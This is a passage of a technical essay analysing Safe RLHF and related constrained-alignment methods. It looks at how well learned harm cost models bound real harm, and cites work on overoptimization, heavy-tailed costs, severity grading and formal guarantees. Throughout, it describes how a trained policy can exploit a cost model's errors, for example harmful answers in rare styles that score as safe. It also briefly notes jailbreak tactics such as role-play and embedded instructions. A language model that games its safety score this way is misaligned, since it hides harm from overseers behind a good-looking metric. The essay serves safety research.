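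For a general cost model, a margin of 3 is enough if ε√(1 + χ²) ≤ 3. This allows χ² to be at most 8 when ε is 1 point and at most 1.25 when ε is 2 points. When ε is 3 points, the policy can't move at all. For scale, best-of-n sampling with continuous scores has 1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1). With ε = 1, a margin of 3 is therefore guaranteed to cover the best of 17 responses but not the best of 18. The bound rises to 22 points for the best of 1,000 and 173 points for the best of 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried.

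These numbers describe the worst case, in which the cost model's errors are concentrated on the responses that the policy comes to favor. If the errors are unrelated to what training selects for, the average error may barely change. The last two rows of the table nearly reach the bound because the example puts all the errors where the reward is highest. To calculate the bound, a developer needs an estimate of ε, which requires some measurement of the true cost, and an estimate of χ², which can depend heavily on rare responses.

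#### Why low error in training isn't enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a small average error on the training data guarantees a good policy. The paper studies rewards, but the same argument applies to a cost score that makes harmful text look safe. If every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough average error does guarantee a good policy, but the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the least likely response. A language model can give so many different responses that the required accuracy is unattainable.

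Fluri and colleagues' negative results rely on rare responses. Suppose people can express a harmful answer in 100 non-overlapping styles, such as different languages. In any training set, at least one style makes up 1 percent of the data or less. A reward model could be wrong about that style by the full range of the reward and still have an average error of at most 1 percent of the range. If it gives that style the highest reward, the policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the harmful answer in that style. In one of their examples, the harmful answers have a cat emoji in place of every space.

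A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that, for RLHF with a KL penalty, data from the starting model isn't safe in their sense if every prompt has a bad response that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to produce. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

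Fluri and colleagues note that their analysis is worst-case. It counts training data as unsafe if even one reward model that fits the data well would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they leave open how much these failures explain errors in practice.

Another reason to expect better in practice is that PPO learns from responses it samples, so it can't exploit an error it never encounters. If the starting model would write in cat emojis once in a trillion responses, training will almost certainly never sample one and reinforce it, even if the cost model wrongly gives it a low cost. But the 14 missed responses in the selection example make up 1.4 percent of the starting model's output, so they would turn up in almost any large batch. In practice, a cost model's moderately common mistakes are probably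 a bigger concern than the very rare responses the theorem depends on.

### Does the KL penalty prevent exploitation?

The usual defence is a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

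In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With a single proxy, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this significantly reduced the final gold score.

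They also trained five copies of the proxy on the same data with different random seeds, then optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With these conservative scores, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough to eliminate overoptimization, with no notable loss of performance. Without any KL penalty, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Averaging the five scores was less reliable, because one badly mistaken copy could pull the average up. In best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, the plain average still overoptimized, while the two conservative scores did not.

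Coste and colleagues' proxies agreed with 60 to 75 percent of the validation labels, and Safe RLHF's cost models ranked 70 to 76 percent of pairs correctly. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but Safe RLHF's cost models aren't obviously too accurate to exploit. Safe RLHF's coefficient of 0.1 can't be compared directly with 0.01 and 0.2, because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the scores. For cost, the cautious choice would be the highest of the five scores, but it would still miss any harm that all five copies underrate because they learned from the same labels.

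#### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail badly if the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough. Suppose one response in a million from the starting model has a cost score of −300, by mistake, and all the others score 3. If the policy gives these strange responses 1 percent of the time, its average score is

0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (−300) = −0.03,

and it meets a limit of zero while 99 percent of its responses score as harmful. The KL divergence is only 0.01·ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.999999), or about 0.08. For comparison, choosing the better of two samples has a KL divergence of 0.19.

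The KL divergence is small because it grows only with the logarithm of how rare the responses were under the starting model. Suppose a score of −M has probability 1/M² under that model, and the policy raises this to 1/√M. The average score then falls by about √M, while the KL divergence is at most about 1.5·ln(M)/√M. As M grows, the fall in the average score grows without limit and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, so no penalty coefficient can prevent the shift. The penalty works much better with a lighter tail. If a score of −300 had a starting probability of e^(−300), giving it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 2.9, more than 30 times as much as if the starting probability were 1/300².

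In the example with one strange response in a million, the chi-squared divergence (χ²) is about 100, although the KL divergence is only 0.08. χ² must be large whenever the KL divergence is, since 1 + χ² is at least e^KL, but it can also be large when the KL divergence is small. So a developer who relies on the bound ε√(1 + χ²) can't substitute a KL measurement for χ².

Safe RLHF's cost scores probably don't have such a tail. The greeting on the model card scored −10.75, far from −300, and the one-in-a-million responses would have to be sampled during training before they could be reinforced. Clipping very low scores would prevent this failure, as would limiting the cost to between 0 and 1. Neither change would help with the selection example, in which no score is extreme.

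### Does retraining the cost model fix the errors?

In each round, Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model on labeled responses from the latest policy. If the first policy had learned to give a type of harmful answer that the first cost model missed, those answers would be common in the new data and labeled harmful, so the new cost model could learn to recognize them. The team sampled the responses at four temperatures, from nearly deterministic to quite random, which gave the new model more varied text than the policy's typical answers.

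Retraining the cost model also improves the bound, because χ² then measures only how far the policy has moved since the last round of labels. If each round multiplies √(1 + χ²) by 3, collecting new labels every round keeps the factor at 3. With a single cost model, it could reach 27 after three rounds if each round changed an unrelated feature of the responses.

However, Dai and colleagues also reset the KL penalty's reference model at the start of each round to the policy from the previous round, so the penalty never limits the total distance from the original model. Another loss term keeps the policy close to the original instruction data, but they reduced its weight from 8 in the first round to 2 and then 1. Both choices make sense if each new cost model is reliable near the latest policy, and they make the method more dependent on the new labels.

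The prompts that researchers added between rounds helped in a different way, mainly by showing where the policy fails on requests that the earlier data didn't cover. Besides partial harmfulness, Dai and colleagues describe successful attacks that used role-play, asked for the advantages of something harmful, or embedded harmful instructions in a longer command. For example, Beaver-v1 wrote a program that judged government officials by race, and Beaver-v3 refused the same request. The policy can also exploit the cost model on the old prompts, and finding this requires fresh labels for new responses to those prompts.

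Retraining a policy can also make a scoring model perform worse. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied what happens as a policy learns to satisfy a requirement and failures become rare. A response succeeds only if it meets two requirements, F and M, and a scoring model is supposed to check F. Developers might judge that model by its AUC, the chance that a random successful response scores higher than a random failed one. This works if most failures violate F. Once the policy reliably satisfies F, most remaining failures violate only M, and checking F gives no basis for scoring them lower than successes.

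One of their experiments used grade-school math problems, with F as the correct answer format. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42 to 98 percent and the share of successful answers from 30 to 65 percent. The format checker's AUC for predicting success fell from 0.92 to 0.51, about chance level, although it still identified badly formatted answers with 99.5 percent accuracy. Even a perfect format checker's AUC would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52.

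Retraining the checker on new responses after such a fall could do serious harm. In a study with electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining on overall success or failure made the checker worse at its own task on responses from outside the current policy, and led to more constraint violations. Keeping examples of the original failures in the training data prevented this. In a separate test on text, correct labels for F were not enough when only eight examples of the relevant failure remained.

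None of these experiments used a cost model for harm, but harmlessness and helpfulness fit the same pattern. Safe RLHF avoids part of the problem because its annotators label harm separately from helpfulness, but it can still run short of harmful examples. Annotators judged 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's responses to be harmful. At that rate, 1,000 new responses would contain about 25 harmful ones, or fewer than two for each of the 14 harm categories. Dai and colleagues' search for difficult prompts helps to find more. A fourth round that trained only on new responses to ordinary prompts might have produced a worse cost model than the third round did.

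Retraining the cost model can correct its errors only after a policy has exploited them. The policy released after the last round was trained against the latest cost model, and no later retraining has corrected that model's errors.

### Can developers stop in time?

If exploitation grows during training, a developer could stop before it becomes serious, but the cost score can't show when to stop. In the selection example, the average score stays the same while the harmful share rises from 1.8 to 27 percent. Someone has to evaluate responses from several stages of the run, as Dai and colleagues did.

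A few hundred labeled responses would be enough to detect a large change. In the example, a sample of 300 should include about 5 harmful responses at the start and about 80 at the end. But a developer would need around 4,000 labels for each stage to distinguish a harmful share of 2 percent from one of 3 percent with reasonable confidence. Choosing the stage with the fewest harmful labels also tends to select one whose count was low by chance, so the developer would need to estimate its harmful share again with new labels.

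Training may have no single good stopping point. Moskovitz and colleagues note that when training uses several learned scores, each can stop being informative at a different time. The reward model might still be useful after the policy has begun to exploit the cost model. Stopping then gives up some helpfulness, while continuing adds harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

### Evidence from constrained training

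No published study seems to have repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment for a harm constraint while recording a separate gold cost throughout training. The plots in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* can't show whether the policy exploited the cost model's errors, because their cost scores come from the same model used in training, and a policy that exploited its errors would look safer.

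Human annotators labeled 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's responses harmful. They would have labeled far more of them harmful if exploitation had been anywhere near as strong as in the selection example. This is good evidence against a collapse on the evaluation prompts, but it can't show whether the harmful share was lower earlier in the final round.

Pandit and colleagues' comparison of two cost models offers another check, although they didn't design it for this purpose. If a policy learns its own cost model's mistakes, its harmful responses should get past that model more easily than past a different one. For each policy, the share of passed responses that were unsafe differed by less than one percentage point between the two cost models, which doesn't suggest that the policies exploited either model in particular. The test is weak because the older model passed few responses at a doubtful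 cutoff, and the two models may share some errors.

It would be fairly easy to test directly whether training exploits the cost model's errors. Researchers could use a large cost model as the gold judge, train a smaller proxy on its labels, and run Safe RLHF against the proxy at several cost limits. They would record λ, the average proxy and gold costs, and the share of responses with a gold cost above zero. If training exploits the proxy's errors, the average proxy cost should settle near the limit while the average gold cost begins to rise. Repeating the run with the reward model switched off would show how much of that rise comes from optimizing for reward.

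## Do the scores reflect how severe a harm is?

A cost model can rank every pair of responses correctly, and keep doing so during training, without measuring how much harm each response does. Safe RLHF averages the scores, which makes sense only if the distances between them are meaningful. Ordinal scores give only an order, like places in a race, while cardinal scores also give the size of the differences, like finishing times. Bradley–Terry scores fall in between, because the distance between two scores reflects how often annotators agree on which response is more harmful, not how much more harm it does.

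### What a score difference measures

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' cost scores is the log-odds that an annotator picks one as worse. Suppose annotators judge a rude reply worse than a refusal 99 percent of the time, and judge working instructions for making a poison worse than a refusal just as often. Both then score ln 99, or about 4.6 points, above the refusal. The scores don't reflect the difference in severity because they measure only how sure annotators are that a response is worse.

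Safe RLHF's annotators rank only responses to the same prompt, so they never compare the rude reply to a homework question with the instructions given in reply to a question about poisons. If they did, nearly all of them would call the instructions worse, and the cost model would have to score the two differently. The safety labels are the only data that relate replies to different prompts, and annotators can be equally sure that both of these replies are harmful.

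The table shows two invented policies. Refusals score −2.3, while rude replies and dangerous instructions both score 2.3. In arbitrary units, the harm is 0 for a refusal, 1 for a rude reply and 100 for dangerous instructions.

| Policy | Refusals | Rude replies | Dangerous instructions | Average score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0% | −1.38 | 0.2 |
| B | 80% | 0% | 20% | −1.38 | 20 |

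Policy B's expected harm is a hundred times policy A's, yet both would move the multiplier λ by the same amount and have the same chance of passing HC-RLHF's held-out test. They also have the same predicted share of harmful labels, so either both policies would meet a limit on that share or neither would.

A limit on the average score can favor the more harmful policy. Suppose the average must be at most −1, policy A is rude 45 percent of the time, and policy B gives dangerous instructions 10 percent of the time. Policy A fails with an average of −0.23, while policy B passes with an average of −1.84, even though its expected harm is 22 times that of A.

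Score differences would track severity if annotators perceived the severity of each response with some random error that was equally large for every response. The difference between two scores would then be the gap in perceived severity divided by the size of the error. This assumption is doubtful, because people spot an insult at once but may struggle to see that a confident paragraph about medication is dangerous. Large gaps are also hard to measure. At a difference of 10 points, annotators would judge the milder response to be worse only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so no realistic dataset could distinguish a difference of 10 points from one of 20.

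The average cost score might not be meaningful even if annotators perceived severity perfectly. In its original form, the Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength w, and a beats b with probability w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)). The score is the logarithm of w. Suppose annotators judged severity by ratios, so that when one response had 100 times the harm of another, they picked it as worse about 99 percent of the time. Then w would be the harm itself, and the cost score would be the logarithm of the harm. A policy whose responses all have harm 1 would have an average score of zero. A policy whose responses have harm 0.001 half the time and 1,000 the other half would also have an average score of zero, although its average harm is about 500.

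Training on labels alone, as in CS-RLHF, doesn't make the scores reflect severity either. Pandit and colleagues label two example responses safe. One tells a novelist to have the character call a locksmith and scores 0.05. The other refuses to help someone get data from government databases and scores 0.35. The refusal scores seven times as high because the classifier is less confident that it is safe, not because it does seven times the harm.

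### Heavy-tailed costs and the dead zone

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that cost models of this kind underestimate expected cost. They work mainly with simulated robots, where the true cost is known. An annotator, or a program standing in for one, compares two trajectories (records of everything the robot did in an episode) and labels each one safe or unsafe. Their cost model learns from the same two kinds of loss term as Safe RLHF's.

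In these tasks the true costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are more common than in a bell curve. Li and colleagues explain that a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others, so a few episodes have very high costs. They claim that Bradley–Terry models tend to infer a roughly symmetric distribution instead, which misses the extreme values and underestimates the average.

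A policy can satisfy the learned constraint while exceeding the true cost limit, even if the cost model makes no ranking or labeling errors. Suppose the limit on average cost is 20, and that eight trajectories have a true cost of 10 each and two have a true cost of 100 each. The average is 28, above the limit. A cost model that scores the eight at −2 and the two at 3 ranks them correctly and puts each on the correct side of zero, but the average score is −1, so the policy passes. For the average to reach zero, the two bad trajectories would need scores of 8.

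Li and colleagues report the symmetry as an observation and don't prove it. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise in each comparison is symmetrically distributed, but nothing about how the scores are distributed. The tail is more likely missing because the loss flattens out. Once a trajectory scores 5 points above the trajectories it is compared with, raising its score further hardly reduces the loss, whether its true cost is 30 or 300.

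#### What the theorems prove

Li and colleagues address this by adding a "dead zone" above the threshold. For a trajectory labeled unsafe, they replace the loss −log σ(C) with −log σ(C − δ), where δ is a positive number, usually 1. The loss for safe trajectories stays the same. Training then pushes C for unsafe trajectories toward values above δ, not just above zero.

Their proof follows one unsafe trajectory's score during gradient descent. The new loss always pushes the score up more strongly than the old one, so with the same starting score and learning rate, the score is higher after every step under the new loss. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier right tail, meaning that a score is more likely to exceed any given positive value.

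The same argument shows that the dead zone can raise a score by at most δ. If F(C) is the score after one step with the ordinary loss, the score after one step with the dead zone is δ + F(C − δ). After t steps, the score with the dead zone is δ plus what the ordinary loss would have reached from a starting point δ lower. A lower starting point always leads to a lower score under the ordinary loss, so the increase is less than δ. In the example with ten trajectories, a dead zone of 1 would raise the average from −1 to at most −0.8.

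The theorems prove a limited upward shift in scores. The shift is the same for a slight violation and a catastrophic one if their scores start out equal, because the loss uses only the unsafe label. A limited shift also can't turn a light-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one in the usual technical sense. The theorems don't imply that the learned tail matches the true one, though full training may behave differently because they leave out the ranking loss and the way a neural network links different scores.

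#### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the whole method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), on six robot tasks, with five runs each. In three tasks the robot must stay below a speed limit, and in the other three (Goal, Push and Button) it must avoid collisions. They compared PbCRL with a policy trained on the true cost and with one trained on a cost learned using Safe RLHF's method. The table gives the average true cost of each final policy.

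| Task | Limit | Trained on true cost | Safe RLHF's cost learning | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

Policies trained with Safe RLHF's cost learning exceeded the cost limit by 12 to 35 percent in five of the six tasks. PbCRL's average cost stayed within the limit in all six, but it earned less reward than Safe RLHF, with 23.41 against 24.26 in Goal and 3.20 against 4.09 in Push. A third method, from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, overestimated costs so badly in Button that its policy earned negative reward.

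In Button, the policy trained with Safe RLHF's method met the learned constraint but violated the real one. Its average learned cost was −0.51, just inside the limit of zero, while its true cost was 27 percent over its limit. The accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem, since Safe RLHF's cost model classified trajectories slightly more accurately than PbCRL's, at 82 percent against 80.

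Li and colleagues compared the whole distributions of learned and true costs using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the learned costs would have to move to match the true ones. PbCRL's distance was 16.8 in Goal, 20.3 in Push and 44.3 in Button, compared with 42.7, 36.5 and 78.8 for Safe RLHF's method. The results for Goal show that the size of the dead zone mattered a great deal.

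| Dead zone δ | Distance from true costs | True average cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 28.05 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 | 27.46 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 18.50 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 16.49 |

A dead zone of 2 is too large. It makes the policy too cautious, and the learned distribution moves away from the true one again. The best value had to be found by experiment, and calculating the distance in the middle column requires knowing the true costs. PbCRL adjusts δ during training by using fresh labels to match the predicted share of unsafe trajectories to the labeled share, which corrects for how often violations happen but not for how severe they are.

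Fresh labels during policy training also helped keep the cost down. Without them, the cost was 22.70 in Goal and 37.48 in Push, both over the limit. An extra loss term meant to spread out the cost model's scores barely changed the final cost in Goal but raised the reward from 20.7 to 23.4.

A better fit to the cost distribution can't fully explain PbCRL's advantage. On a simulated driving task with a blocked road, the two learned distributions were almost equally close to the true one, at 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for Safe RLHF's method, but Li and colleagues report that only PbCRL stayed within the limit.

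#### What carries over to text

Correct rankings and labels don't guarantee a correct average, for responses as much as for trajectories. A robot's heavy tail comes from collisions or speeding steps that add up over an episode, whereas Safe RLHF gives each complete response a single score. Harm from text could well be heavy-tailed for another reason, because a few responses might help someone kill many people while most harmful ones do little, but nobody has measured the distribution.

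Without true costs, a developer also couldn't tell whether a dead zone of 1 was right for a chatbot. The robot preferences came from a program that knew the true cost and made no mistakes. When Li and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the preferences in Goal, PbCRL's learned costs were still much closer to the truth (36.8 against 60.1), but at 30 percent they were slightly further away (82.8 against 79.6). If Safe RLHF's annotators are equally likely to disagree on every pair, their agreement rate corresponds to flipping about 21 percent of the preferences, between these two levels.

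Li and colleagues ran a small experiment on text, training a 1-billion-parameter model on the Safe RLHF dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and PbCRL's harmlessness win rate was 82.1 percent, compared with 76.5 percent for Safe RLHF. The average cost scores were nearly identical, at −3.03 and −2.97. PbCRL may well have produced less harmful text, but a win rate measures how often one response beats another, so it can't show that the cost model had learned which harms are severe.

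### Datasets that grade severity

One could instead ask annotators about severity. The text dataset *PKU-SafeRLHF* has graded safety labels, which its developers used to train a moderation model. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to models that accept images as well as text. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, labels each unsafe exchange as minor, moderate or severe.

The paper also defines a 7-point safety scale for responses. Scores from −1 to −3 mean increasing harm, 0 and 1 are for plain refusals, and 2 and 3 are for refusals that also warn and advise the user. Only the negative scores therefore measure harm, while the top scores measure how responsible a response sounds. The paper justifies its annotation process by citing evidence that GPT-4o labels about as well as people do, which suggests that a language model assigned at least some of the scores.

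A separate rubric for the images shows how hard it is to grade severity across different kinds of harm. It defines the levels within each category. For dangerous behavior, skateboarding in a public park is minor and cliff jumping without safety gear is severe. Photographs of infidelity are severe for deception in personal relationships, and explicit propaganda that incites harm is severe for terrorism. The photographs and the propaganda get the same grade because each is near the top of its own category, so the grades can rank harms within a category but can't be used to compare harms across categories.

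The constraint in *Safe RLHF-V* uses only the order of the safety scores and the safe or unsafe label, not the size of the scores, because its cost model has the same loss as Safe RLHF's, apart from a factor that sets the weight of the label terms. The cost model learns that a response scored −3 is worse than one scored −1, exactly as it would if the first were scored −2.

The grades were used to train a separate moderation model, Beaver-Guard-V, which filters prompts and responses. They seem to contain useful information. A version trained on graded labels classified content as safe or unsafe with 85 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 20 percent of safe content, compared with 78 percent and 47 percent for a version trained on binary labels.

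A developer could put the severity grades into the constraint by giving each one a number, but the labels don't determine what those numbers should be. Suppose 9 percent of one policy's responses are minor harms and 2 percent of another's are severe harms, with no other harms. If minor, moderate and severe harms count as 1, 2 and 3, the expected costs are 0.09 and 0.06, and the policy with severe harms looks safer. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, the expected costs are 0.09 and 2, and the same policy looks about 22 times worse.

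### Constraints on the tail

Several methods keep the learned score but constrain more than its average. The most common tail measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score among the worst outcomes, such as the highest-scoring tenth of responses. A limit on CVaR prevents a large number of harmless responses from offsetting a few very high scores.

A stricter requirement is first-order stochastic dominance over a reference policy, which means the new policy's cost scores must be no higher than the reference's at every quantile. For example, its median cost and its 90th-percentile cost must each be no higher than the reference's.

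Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build a training method on this idea, called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). The lead author also developed HC-RLHF. Full dominance is hard to enforce, so they relax it. Writing Q(q) for the cost score at quantile q, they require

∫ w(q)·max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where w is a weighting over quantiles and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights spread attention over the whole distribution, and putting all the weight on the worst tenth gives a version based on CVaR. During training, the algorithm estimates the quantiles from sampled responses and smooths the comparison so that it can follow a gradient.

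The relaxed constraint adds up improvements and ignores deterioration. Suppose 90 percent of the reference policy's responses score 0 and the rest score 5, while 90 percent of the new policy's responses score −12 and the rest score 20. With equal weights, the left side is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the new policy meets the published requirement of κ = 10 even though its worst tenth scores 20 instead of 5. The average score falls by only 9.3, which illustrates that the equal-weight version is generally easier to satisfy than a requirement to lower the average by κ. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the left side is zero and the new policy correctly fails.

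Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs the deterioration to vanish. They say it typically approaches zero near the end of training.

Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each of seven weightings. According to the cost model, 97 percent of responses from the CVaR version were safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF, 92 percent for the equal-weight version and 55 percent for the starting model. The CVaR version had a higher average cost score than Safe RLHF but a lower tail average, so training changed the shape of the distribution as intended. The same cost model had guided the training. They say they trained the cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't fix a zero point, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

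As an outside check, GPT-4o-mini compared responses to HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The version with exponentially increasing weights beat Safe RLHF in 28 percent of comparisons, lost in 20 percent and tied in the rest. The CVaR version won 29 percent and lost 25 percent, a lead smaller than the variation between runs. This is modest evidence that putting more weight on the tail helps with unfamiliar prompts.

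None of these constraints can account for differences in severity that the scores don't reflect. Policies A and B in the first table have exactly the same distribution of scores, so the average over the worst tenth is 2.3 for both, every quantile is the same, and each policy trivially dominates the other. Both policies therefore satisfy any given constraint on the distribution of scores, or neither does, whatever weighting the constraint uses. Tail constraints also give the least weight to harmful responses that the cost model misses, because those responses have low scores.

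Unlike averages and CVaR, full dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. If true harm rises with the score in the same way for every prompt, a policy that dominates the reference has no more expected harm than the reference, whether a score of 8 is twice or a thousand times as bad as a score of 4. But this requires the scores to order responses correctly across prompts, which rankings within a prompt don't ensure. RAD's relaxed version does depend on the scale, because it measures κ in points of cost score.

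### The case for ordinal scores

The main argument for using comparisons in Safe RLHF, despite these problems, is that people can compare responses more reliably than they can rate them. If a strict annotator rates every response two points more harmful than a lenient one does, they will still agree on which of two responses is worse. Severity ratings need all annotators to share a scale, and for harm that scale would have to cover insults, fraud and mass murder. The ratings could look precise but mostly reflect each annotator's habits.

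*Safe RLHF-V* offers some support from practice. It reports that annotators looked at different parts of an image and gave inconsistent safety labels, and it introduced the three grades partly to reduce this. Choosing between "minor" and "severe" is still much easier than saying how many minor harms equal a severe one. That judgement is partly about values, and it isn't obvious that a cost model should learn it from paid annotators who were never asked about it.

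Developers can avoid some of these judgements by setting a separate limit for each category of harm. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own multiplier, and Safe RLHF's annotators already check every category. A developer might allow insults in at most 25 percent of responses to a deliberately provocative set of prompts, and dangerous instructions in at most 0.01 percent. Policy A would pass and policy B would fail. Nobody would have to decide how many insults equal one poison recipe, and a reduction in insults could never offset an increase in recipes.

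Someone still has to choose the limits, and that choice reflects a view about severity, but others can read and dispute it. Severity also varies within a category. A privacy violation can be guessing a stranger's age or giving a stalker someone's address. Severity grades could help here without being converted to numbers, if the developer sets a separate, much lower limit for severe cases in each category.

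The strictest limits would be the hardest to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses fall into a category, a developer would need about 30,000 labeled responses with no cases among them. Training would also need enough examples of each rare harm for a cost model to recognize it, and it would have to adjust more multipliers at once.

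## Can a guarantee be carried from the score to harm?

A limit on the average cost score limits average harm only if the cost model's average error on the trained policy's responses is also bounded. A developer can prove such a bound under assumptions about the annotators and the data. Alternatively, the developer can constrain a deliberate overestimate of cost, or have people label the trained policy's responses in the final check instead of using the score.

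### Theorems about the true cost

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, state the constraint in terms of an unknown cost C*, and bound how far their policy can violate it. Their method, PD-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward or cost model. For a given multiplier λ, the best policy π and the starting model π₀ together determine the cost:

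C(y, x) = [R(y, x) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))]/λ + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons can train the policy directly. A first round of DPO on helpfulness comparisons supplies R.

After each of K rounds, the algorithm estimates the policy's average true cost from human labels and uses the estimate to adjust λ. It samples N responses, asks for M safe-or-unsafe labels on each, converts each response's share of unsafe labels into log-odds, and averages the results. The final policy picks one of the K trained policies at random. With probability 1 − δ, its average true cost exceeds zero by at most a sum of four errors, up to constants.

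| Source of error | Shrinks with |
|---|---|
| The multiplier has not settled | Rounds of training, K |
| The sampled responses differ from the policy's average | Responses sampled per round, N |
| Annotators' labels are noisy | Labels per response, M |
| Comparisons don't determine every response's cost | Comparisons that cover what the policies may say |

A shift b(x) that changes every score for a prompt equally can't be detected from comparisons, but PD-DPO doesn't need to detect it. The proof includes the learned cost's average error on the trained policy's responses and its average error on the ideal policy's responses, with opposite signs. Both averages use the same prompts, so b(x) cancels, and only the human labels fix the zero point. However, the printed proof bounds the two errors separately. For a fixed regularization constant, that part of the bound stays above zero no matter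 how many comparisons are added, although Du and colleagues say the violation can get arbitrarily close to zero. Bounding the difference between the two errors would avoid this problem.

The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. The theorem treats the cost of every prompt and response as a separate unknown, so a label for one response provides no information about a nearly identical one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible responses of ten tokens, and the bound grows with the square root of that number. Each response also needs many labels, because log-odds are hard to estimate near 0 or 1. A response with a true cost of −3 has a 4.7 percent chance of an unsafe label, so 20 labels would all be "safe" 38 percent of the time, which would make the estimated cost minus infinity. If costs can be as large as 5, with N = 1,000, K = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound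 requires more than 350,000 labels for each response, even before accounting for the number of possible responses.

Du and colleagues did not collect such labels for their experiments. They either fixed λ or adjusted it with the unified Beaver cost model, so they again enforced a limit on a score. When they raised the limit from 1.4 to 1.6, the average cost according to the first-round Beaver cost model rose from −2.5 to 5.6. The runs lasted only 20 training steps, but the result suggests that a small change in the limit on one cost model's score can produce a large change in another's.

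#### A bound from known features

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid treating every response separately. They assume that the true reward and cost are both weighted sums of d known features of the prompt and response. Their method, SACPO, trains a policy for helpfulness and then retrains it for safety, or the reverse. Their safety theorem begins by supposing that the policy's average learned cost already meets the limit τ. What remains to bound is the average error:

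E[C*] − τ ≤ E[C* − C] ≤ α·E[U],

where every expectation is over the trained policy's responses. U measures how unusual a response's features are compared with the training data, and α depends on the number of features, the range of the scores and the confidence level.

A developer could estimate the right-hand side by sampling from the trained policy, but Wachi and colleagues rewrite it as an average over the ideal policy's responses. This adds a factor that grows exponentially with the errors in reward, cost and λ, divided by β. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the factor is about 7 if both scores have errors of 0.05, and about 22,000 if the errors are 0.25. The earlier form of the bound is tighter, and it is easier to use because the ideal policy is unknown.

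Even that form needs a great deal of data. For paired comparisons, α grows roughly as e^B·√d, where B bounds the size of the scores and d is the number of features. With B = 5 and 4,000 features, reducing α·U to one point would take about 360 billion comparisons, ignoring constant factors and assuming that the policy's responses resemble the data. SACPO's experiments used a dataset with a little over 30,000 comparisons.

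The zero point is also less secure than in PD-DPO. Subtracting the features of two responses to the same prompt cancels any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, so U stays large in that direction however many comparisons there are. Training on safety labels would reduce it, but when Wachi and colleagues replaced comparisons with labels in the safety step, the policy performed significantly worse. They leave the explanation to future work. DPO also leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, so a developer who used only comparisons would have no average cost to check against τ. The main experiments report how often GPT-4 preferred each policy to the starting model, but not whether any policy met a limit.

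#### Which assumptions can a developer test?

The theorems assume that annotators' comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model of C*. Repeated judgements can test the model's form. If annotators call a worse than b 73 percent of the time, and b worse than c 73 percent of the time, they should call a worse than c 88 percent of the time. Labels and rankings should also imply the same scores. But passing these tests would show only that some function explains the annotators' choices. The proofs use no other property of C*, so they would be equally valid if C* measured how alarming a response sounds rather than how harmful it is.

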